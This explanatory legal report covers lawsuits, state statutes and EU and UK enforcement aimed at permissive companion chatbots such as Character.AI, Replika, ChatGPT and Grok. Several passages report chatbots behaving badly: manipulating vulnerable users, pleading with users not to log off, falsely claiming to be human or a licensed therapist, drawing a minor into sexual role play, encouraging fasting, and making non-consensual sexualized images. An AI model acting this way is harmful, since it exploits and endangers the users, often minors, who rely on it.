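With Florida's case, nine state courts are now considering many of the same claims and could rule differently, so OpenAI can't end the litigation by winning in one state. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and broke state laws on consumer protection and children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny.

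Stan compares these lawsuits to the ones nearly every state brought against tobacco companies in the 1990s, which led to settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The states are using a similar strategy, but with much weaker scientific evidence. By the 1990s researchers had shown beyond serious doubt that cigarettes kill, whereas studies of companion chatbots have found small and conflicting average effects. This is another reason for states to emphasize deception, which requires less proof of injury.

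### Actions against openly permissive products

State lawsuits over chatbots have mostly targeted companies that advertise safety, as we would expect from the law. But ChatGPT and Character.AI also have many users, and several families have sued over deaths, which could also explain why states targeted them. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that candor protects a permissive company.

The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon brought against SpaceX in November over Grok's sexual deepfakes, and California's investigation of xAI, may be a better test. It would be hard to accuse the companies of hiding that Grok was "spicy", but the people in the pictures never chose the product, so they can't be faulted for not avoiding it. The states may still have to show that their consumer statutes protect people who weren't customers.

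Texas has looked at what particular personas claim to be. In August 2025 its attorney general accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with claims about mental health, according to the headline of a news article that the Kentucky Attorney General cites. A character that calls itself a licensed therapist makes a false claim that a state can check, even if the product is otherwise openly permissive. The company could reply that a user wrote the character's description, or that an on-screen warning made clear it was fiction. Those replies are more convincing when the person chatting is an adult.

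### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they approved characters, made money from engagement, and tested for harm to children and teenagers. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry.

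In January 2025, three organizations filed a 67-page complaint with the FTC against Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. They alleged that Luka had used fake testimonials and manipulated vulnerable users into paying for upgrades (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Fake testimonials would be deceptive no matter how permissive the chatbot was.

A complaint of this kind doesn't start a lawsuit, and the FTC is free to ignore it. The agency does not appear to have announced any action against Luka, although Italy's data protection authority fined the company a few months after the complaint.

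In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened a broader investigation into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken consumer protection law. An agency spokesperson confirmed the investigation to CBS News on September 30 (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

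The subjects of the FTC's investigation could include companion chatbots, but the agency hasn't said that they do. Early reports linked the investigation to wider fears about AI safety. It may therefore do little about chatbots that play jealous girlfriends or engage in sexual role play, even if it ends in large penalties.

### Public and private lawsuits

Unlike a family suing over a suicide, a state can win a deception case without proving that the chatbot injured anyone. An unfairness case does require injury, but the state can rely on injuries to consumers as a group. States can also demand internal documents before they sue, which is how Kentucky got the material it later unredacted.

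Private plaintiffs can sometimes use the same statutes. Megan Garcia included a claim under Florida's deceptive practices act in her suit over her son's death, and the claim survived the motion to dismiss in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

| Case or investigation | Began | Ruling on consumer protection claims by early December 2026 |
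|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (private suit) | 2024 | Claim survived a motion to dismiss; case then settled |
| Kentucky v. TikTok (not a chatbot case) | October 2024 | Claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| FTC inquiry into companion chatbots | September 2025 | None; no lawsuit |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | January 2026 | None reported |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | June 2026 | None reported |
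| FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Summer 2026 | None; no lawsuit |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | None reported |

No court in these cases has found that a chatbot company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. But lawsuits can change companies' behavior before a judge rules. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies have already begun changing their policies in case a state investigates them.

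The disadvantage of public enforcement is that officials choose the cases. An attorney general may sue a famous company rather than a small companion app with worse safeguards, or lose interest after an election. Outside lawyers can help a state with limited staff, as the firm Motley Rice is doing in Kentucky, but an official still has to decide to sue.

Officials also decide which remedies to seek, and their aims may differ from a family's. Civil penalties normally go to the government. A court might also order refunds for misled subscribers, but refunding a monthly subscription would do very little for parents who had lost a child.

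## What companion chatbot laws require and who can enforce them

Consumer protection statutes are so general that a company can only guess which features of a companion chatbot a court will consider unfair. Since 2025, states have also passed laws with specific rules for these products. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven such states by June 2026, and Hawaii became the twelfth by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

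The laws let adults have most of what a permissive companion chatbot offers. They mainly govern who can access the chatbot, what its operator must disclose and how the chatbot treats minors.

### Which products the laws cover

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot with these capabilities is covered however the company markets it. Ani clearly meets the definition, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect some general-purpose chatbots to meet it too.

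The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition. It covers a system only if it is designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A chatbot that discusses feelings only after the user brings them up might not be covered. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Nearly all the laws exempt business tools and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

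The duties fall on the operator, which in California, Oregon and Washington means whoever makes the chatbot available in the state. A user who writes a cruel character for Character.AI probably has no duties under these laws. When an adult runs an "uncensored" open-weight model at home, which is among the most permissive kinds of chatbot available, probably no one has duties, because that chatbot has no operator.

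### Disclosure and crisis protocols

All twelve laws require operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI. In California and Oregon, operators must tell adults this only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is stricter and requires operators to tell every user at the start of a conversation and again every three hours, or every hour for minors.

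Washington operators must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human, even when talking to adults. The statute makes no exception for role play, so it could interfere with ordinary fiction, such as a scene in which an adult interrogates a murder suspect who insists he is a real man.

Reminders may do little to prevent attachment, since people can grow attached to a chatbot they know is software. Reminders are more likely to help a child whose chatbot keeps claiming to be a real person.

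All twelve laws also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Most prohibit operators from offering the chatbot in the state without one. Washington's protocols must also cover eating disorders. That addresses a weakness Juneja and Lomidze found in Replika, which responded well to explicit suicidal statements but supported a user's plan to fast.

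Oregon requires operators to draw on clinical expertise when deciding how the chatbot should respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This could matter a lot, because Zuromski and colleagues found that people who get a referral may not call.

From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The numbers will be hard to interpret, because a high count could be due to a chatbot that detects distress well or one that has many distressed users.

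### Sex, romance and manipulation

All the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's give minors extra protection, but California's SB 243 gives them very little. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and suggest a break every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. These requirements don't cover romantic role play in text, which was central to Megan Garcia's complaint about Character.AI.

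Oregon and Washington regulate the relationships chatbots form with minors. Both require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romance with a minor or acting hurt when a minor tries to leave. Oregon's law also covers rewards that keep minors chatting, while Washington's covers excessive praise, encouragement to keep secrets from parents, and requests for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship. Once these laws take effect, xAI would probably break both if it knowingly let a minor use Ani, which has a points system, acts jealous and invites users to return.

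Oregon's romance rule has a possible loophole. The statute lists romantic interest and sexual innuendo as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person believe the chatbot was human. An operator could argue that flirting by an obviously artificial cartoon character doesn't count.

States also differ in how much an operator must do to find out whether a user is a minor. SB 243's rules for minors apply only if the operator actually knows a user is a minor, so a company that never asks may never have to follow them. Oregon's also apply if the operator has "reason to believe" a user is a minor, perhaps because she mentions her eighth-grade homework. Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia does too, but only where this is proportionate to the risk that users will access features that can generate sexually explicit content.

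Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A safeguard that works most of the time may not be enough, because a chatbot that only occasionally produces such interactions is still capable of them. In most other states, an operator can defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable.

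In 2025, California lawmakers passed AB 1064, a bill with a similar test, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said he wanted protections that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

| State | Distinctive duties | When extra rules for minors apply | In force |
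|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Disclosure and a crisis protocol | No extra rules | Since November 2025 |
| Oregon | Clinical expertise for repeated crises; no rewards that keep minors chatting | Operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | No claiming to be human, even to adults; protocol covers eating disorders | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | January 1, 2027 |
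| Colorado | Age estimation; limits on posing as a lawyer, dietitian or health care provider | Operator must estimate users' ages | 2027 |
| Connecticut | No companions for minors that are foreseeably capable of listed harms | Operator offers the chatbot to minors | 2027 |

### Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work with lawmakers on a bill to build on SB 243. In 2026 they passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate. Newsom signed it on September 10. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties begin on July 1.

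The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires every operator of a companion chatbot to either determine its users' ages or treat them all as children. Operators will no longer be able to avoid the rules for children by not asking users' ages. Those rules prohibit simulated romance, so a company that wants to sell it to adults will have to check ages.

Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Once the signal arrives, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

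A chatbot on a website may not get an age signal, in which case its operator must meet a standard that California's attorney general is writing for social media companies. Eichen and Leong report that the draft allows facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It does not allow self-declared ages, so asking only for a birth year would not be enough.

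The rules for apps look easier to get around, because a 15-year-old who borrows a parent's phone will appear to be an adult, and the operator can generally rely on that.

Operators that admit children must set the chatbot by default to:

- forget earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17
- send no push notifications
- end a continuous session after one hour
- stop after two hours a day

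Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The rule on emotional support will be hard to apply, because a kind reply to an unhappy child may encourage reliance without anyone intending it.

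Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, these operators must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors must check their compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of most specialist companion apps, don't need audits until 2032.

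The law also addresses a problem Garcia raised when she testified that Character.AI had kept her from reading her son's final messages. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the conversations that indicate self-harm for at least three years. The law doesn't give parents a new right to read these conversations, but they can still request their child's data under California's privacy law.

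An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages, according to the bill history published by CalMatters (2026). The final text contains neither provision.

The move from SB 243 to Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors on January 1, 2027, but the duties that replace them don't begin until July 1. Until then, California's companion chatbot statutes apparently won't require an operator to keep sexually explicit images from a user it knows is 14. Criminal law and negligence law will still apply, and a company would be foolish to switch off its safeguards.

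### Who can sue, and for how much

A user hurt by an operator's violation may have lost little or no money, and few lawyers will take a case over a $20 subscription. SB 243 addresses this by letting anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 in statutory damages per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. Unlike California's general unfair competition law, it doesn't require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property in addition to suffering an injury, so emotional distress may well be enough to sue.

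Oregon, like California, sets a $1,000 minimum for statutory damages. Oregon's minimum applies to a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact". Washington has no minimum. The table in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) matches the statutes, attributing statutory damages to California and Oregon, but the overview attributes them to California and Washington.

Washington treats a violation of its companion chatbot law as an unfair practice under its Consumer Protection Act. That act (*RCW 19.86.090*) lets people sue only if the violation injured their "business or property". A court can award up to three times their actual damages, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. The act doesn't cover physical or emotional injuries, or the medical bills that result from them, according to the law firm Stritmatter.

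| Law | Who can sue under it | What an injured user can recover |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | Injured children and their parents; public prosecutors | Actual damages, with no minimum |
| Oregon | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington | People who lost money or property; the attorney general | Financial losses, which a court may increase |
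| New York | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Nothing under this law |

Oregon's attorney general can't enforce the state's AI companion law, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. An operator can ignore the law without penalty unless an injured user sues.

A hypothetical romance app for adults has failed to detect 2,000 minors among its users. It has no protocol for suicidal users, and each minor suffers distress because the protocol is missing. If a court counts one violation per minor, they can each recover at least $1,000 under SB 243, or at least $2 million in total.

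This works only because the operator broke a duty it owed to every user. If the app had a good crisis protocol but sent the minors sexually explicit pictures, they would have no claim under SB 243, because the operator didn't know they were minors. In Oregon, the pictures could also lead to damages if the operator had reason to believe these users were minors.

Under Washington's rules, the missing protocol would also be a violation, but minors who suffered only distress would recover nothing. Suppose 300 of them had also each lost $40 in subscription fees because of the violation. Their losses would total $12,000, which a court could triple to $36,000.

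| Invented case | California (SB 243) | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 minors distressed, no money lost | At least $2 million | At least $2 million | $0 |
| Same, but 300 of them each lost $40 | At least $2 million | At least $2 million | $12,000 to $36,000 |

The difference comes from the kind of loss each state compensates. Washington relies on a statute meant for people whom businesses have cheated out of money, whereas California and Oregon set damages for the violation itself. Washington's law requires more of operators than SB 243 does but lets an injured child recover much less. The attorney general could still seek penalties from the app's operator, which may deter violations better than a few refunds would.

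Adam's Law shifts California's system toward public enforcement. If the app failed to check ages properly in 2027, prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. For all 2,000 children, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The government would receive the penalties. If the operator had correctly relied on each phone's age signal, it would not have broken the age rule, even though the minors got in.

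The minors couldn't sue over a failed age check, because children can sue only over the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful behavior. Those rules bind only operators that admit children. A child who sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. Adam's Law gives children in California far more detailed protection than SB 243 did, but it lacks the $1,000 minimum that might have helped them find a lawyer. They can still sue under SB 243 if an operator breaks a duty it owes to everyone, and can still bring negligence or product liability claims.

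No lawsuit under SB 243 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The law had been in force for less than a year, and the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, which led to two of the best-known cases, happened before it took effect.

### What adults can still have

Under the California, Oregon and Washington laws, operators can offer adults explicit role play and personas such as a jealous girlfriend or a violent captor. They can also reward adults for long conversations and send them notifications at midnight. A companion chatbot can tell an adult who is trying to log off that it exists only for them. Critics such as Bernstein object to such pleas, but these states forbid them only with minors.

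Companion chatbot laws do not stop a chatbot from arguing that the moon landing was faked. They also largely do not cover images of real people, which Minnesota has tried to regulate through a separate nudification law.

The main limits on content for adults concern self-harm. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it, again with no exception for fiction. A novelist who uses a companion chatbot to write a suicide scene may therefore get more refusals there. A cautious operator might apply Washington's rules everywhere instead of keeping a separate version for one state.

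For most adults, the biggest change will be having to prove their age. In California, an operator that doesn't determine ages will have to give adults the children's version, with flirting removed and memory switched off. Adults who want a more permissive version will have to accept an age check, which on a website could mean showing ID or having their face scanned. The laws therefore leave adults much of their freedom to choose a permissive chatbot, but with some loss of privacy.

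### Lobbying over exemptions

Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana was 13 when she began using Character.AI's chatbots in 2023. Police later found that the chatbots had introduced her to sexual conversations and that she had at first sent replies such as "I'd like it if you stopped". She died by suicide that November. Her mother, who settled a lawsuit against the company in January 2026, asked Colorado lawmakers to make chatbots safer for minors, as NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports.

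NPR found that technology companies had heavily influenced the drafting of many state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 will exempt a majority of the most popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills from Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. They closely resembled Oregon's law but were weaker in three ways:

- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service.
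- They limited injured people's ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which an operator owed minors extra protection. Arizona's rules, for example, covered only minors who held an account.

The first change could matter most for permissive products. It might exempt Grok when people use it inside X but not in the Grok app, though the same company runs both. A broad definition of "chatbot" has little effect if the law excludes the services where most people use chatbots.

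Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The similar wording of the six bills suggests some coordination, but this evidence doesn't prove that Google wrote them all. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role.

The industry also raised a serious privacy objection to stricter rules. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that "there's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". His group argued that even Hawaii's bill, which required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data.

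Leaving enforcement to attorneys general spares companies from frivolous lawsuits, but it works only if those officials have the staff to bring cases. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, warned that many don't. Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska enacted chatbot laws. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill.

### Constitutional challenges

No company appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026, but a challenge might resemble the lawsuits over social media laws. On November 13, NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued New York over a law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). NetChoice argues that the law unconstitutionally compels companies "to speak the state's preferred message", and a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado,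 according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI should be easier to defend in court than a health warning. Courts often let governments require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as the fact that Ani is software. SB 243 also makes operators tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is closer to the warnings NetChoice objects to.

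Rules on what a chatbot may write for minors are probably more vulnerable to legal challenge. Gluck notes that Oregon's limits on simulated romance and emotional dependence may raise First Amendment concerns. Flattery and pleas to stay are not obscene, so states would have to defend these rules on other grounds, perhaps by arguing that the rules regulate a manipulative product feature.

Recent rulings have been more favorable to age checks. The Supreme Court upheld them for websites with a lot of sexual material in 2025, and in June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about its limits on minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick of Techdirt blames the Ohio ruling on a "moral panic". But California's law covers general-purpose chatbots, and a judge might be less willing to require proof of age from adults who want help with a spreadsheet than from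 those who want erotica.

If a court strikes down one rule, the others may survive. California's and Washington's statutes include clauses directing courts to keep the remaining parts. Oregon's has no such clause, but a general Oregon law creates much the same presumption.

### Pending bills and federal preemption

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would go further than most state laws. The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims in federal court. It would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product, which state courts are now deciding separately.

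Neither had become law by September 18, 2026, when NPR reported that the country had no federal law governing AI systems. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also preempt, or override, the states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national framework to replace many state AI laws. The plan depends on Congress because an executive order can't replace these laws by itself. In the order, Trump asked Congress to spare state "child safety protection" laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits this exception with clearing the way for both Republican and Democratic states to regulate companion chatbots.

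The exception may not cover every provision of those laws. Washington's AI reminders and its rule against chatbots claiming to be human apply to adults as well as children, as do the crisis protocols in all twelve states. If Congress preempted state AI laws and read "child safety" narrowly, operators might owe adults none of these protections.

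## European and British rules on permissive chatbots

European and British regulators can investigate a chatbot company, order changes and impose a fine without going to court first, though the company can challenge the decision in court afterwards. An American attorney general usually has to persuade a judge before a company is penalized. Italy's data protection authority used this kind of power to fine the maker of Replika in 2025. Regulators in Britain, Ireland and Brussels opened cases over Grok's images in early 2026, but none is known to have reached a decision.

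Free speech is also a weaker defense in Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain as well as the EU's member states, protects expression but allows proportionate legal restrictions, for example to protect other people's rights. A company can still win by showing that a rule goes too far, but establishing that its chatbot's output is speech helps it less than it would in the United States.

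### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

In February 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy because of risks to children, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It then investigated Luka, the American company behind the app, and fined it €5 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* dates the fine to April 10, 2025.

The Garante applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a company to have a lawful basis, such as consent, for whatever it does with personal data. According to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, Luka had not identified one for Replika by February 2, 2023, and its privacy policy was deficient. As of that date, Luka also had no age checks, either at sign-up or afterward, though it said that minors couldn't use the service. It later added an age check, but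 the Garante found several flaws in it.

None of these findings required proof that Replika had hurt a child, and none made erotic role play between an adult and a chatbot unlawful. The clearest contrast with American law is that Italy fined Replika's developer partly for not asking users' ages, whereas not asking can help a company under California's SB 243.

The suspension probably affected users more than the fine did. Replika blocked new users from erotic conversations in 2023, two years before the Garante finished its case. The EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, reports that the Garante also ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR. The Garante reserved the right to examine separately whether Luka had a legal basis for processing data throughout the AI system's life. Luka could challenge the fine in an Italian court, but no appeal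 appears to have been reported.

The fine goes to the state. Users who want compensation have to sue under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must show some damage beyond the breach itself, though it doesn't have to be serious.

### The investigations of Grok

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so the GDPR also protects people who have never used a chatbot. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry on February 17 into the sexualized images that Grok had apparently made and published on X. The Irish regulator leads for the whole EU because X's European company is based in Ireland. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built in privacy safeguards and assessed the risks beforehand.

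Britain has its own version of the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) opened investigations into X and xAI on February 3, and stressed that it had not yet reached a view on whether either had broken the law.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had moved first, contacting X on January 5 and opening a case a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires social media services to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it quickly. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information. It also announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert.

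On October 14 Ofcom dropped the child-safety duties from the case for now, without making findings on them, so that it could proceed faster on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had earlier found that accounts that had not proved their age could still access some pornography behind X's age gate. This flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and hear X's reply before making a final decision.

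The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) noted that Reuters had tested Grok and found that it would still make sexualized images of people even when told they had not consented. This was not a finding by Ofcom.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is investigating Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act, which gives the largest online platforms extra duties. It announced the case on January 26, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Articles 34 and 35 require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is also checking whether X submitted a risk assessment for Grok before adding it to the platform (The Paypers, *European Commission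 probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*).

The lack of a risk assessment for Grok may be the easiest breach to prove. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X might answer that Grok was a separate product, but Vergnolle argues that each version of Grok was either part of X or a related system that X had to include in its assessments. If she is right, the Commission could find a breach without tracing any picture to a particular failure.

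| Regulator | Opened (2026) | Law | Maximum fine | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | January 12 | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Open; no findings as of October 14 |
| European Commission | January 26 | Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | Undecided |
| ICO | February 3 | UK data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No outcome reported |
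| Irish Data Protection Commission | February 16 | GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No outcome reported |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies. Regulators can act before a court does, but the Commission still took two years to reach its first fine against X under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for breaking transparency rules. X is challenging the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

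Besides imposing fines, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies stop doing business with it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom can seek such an order only while the breach continues. Even an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one.

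### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's case is against X, not xAI, because of a gap in the Online Safety Act. In its February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the act doesn't regulate a chatbot at all if the chatbot:

- lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer
- can't generate pornography

Parliament wrote the act mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites. When Grok posts a fake nude on X, other users can see it, so X has duties on illegal content. If someone makes the same picture in the Grok app and keeps it on their phone, those duties generally don't apply, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks for pornography. The ICO could investigate xAI directly because data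 protection law covers any company that processes personal data, whether or not users share the results.

Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, and since February 6, 2026, creating or requesting one has been a crime too, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*. For private Grok images made during a period of a few months, British law may therefore treat the person who requested the image as a criminal while placing no online safety duty on the company that generated it.

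The gap is odder for companion chatbots, because the act's pornography rules exclude text-only content. A service that generates pornographic images must check users' ages, and in January Ofcom opened a case on that ground against Novi, the company behind Joi.com, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. But a text-only companion that never searches the web and shares nothing between users could engage a 13-year-old in explicit role play, or encourage her to starve herself, without breaching the act. Character.AI is probably covered, at least in part, because its users share characters with one another.

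Eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and some in both groups use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

In February 2026 the British government promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. It is unclear whether those duties are in force. Ofcom's October update still concerned only X, but that isn't strong evidence either way, since a new duty would not normally apply to pictures from the previous winter. The extended duties would not cover legal conversations, which can also harm children.

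The EU faces a similar difficulty because the Digital Services Act was also written for platforms and search engines. But the Commission has applied the act's extra duties to one general chatbot, ChatGPT, as Law360 reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Those duties apply only to large services, so they would not cover a small companion app.

### The AI Act on disclosure and manipulation

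The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they are attached to a social network. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. That exception might cover Ani, an animated character in an app full of AI features, but it is less likely to cover a text companion that claims to be a real woman.

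Article 5 of the EU AI Act could restrict permissive companions more, because it bans certain practices outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. A regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

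Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will suffer if he logs off, and he stays up until four every night and loses his job. The first ban in Article 5 could apply even though he is an adult, whereas American companion chatbot laws mostly forbid such pleas only with minors. But the significant harm that the ban requires would be hard to establish for a typical user, because companion chatbots seem to have little effect on the average adult. No regulator appears to have penalized a companion chatbot under Article 5.

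### The ban on nudification tools

The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the AI Act's ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material took effect on December 2, 2026. The EU added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the Parliament's work on the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

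The EU ban on AI "nudify" apps and non-consensual sexual deepfakes covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

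Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that a general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The ban is therefore more lenient than Minnesota's law, which a company can break without being careless. But the ban also leaves companies to guess what "adequate" means. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

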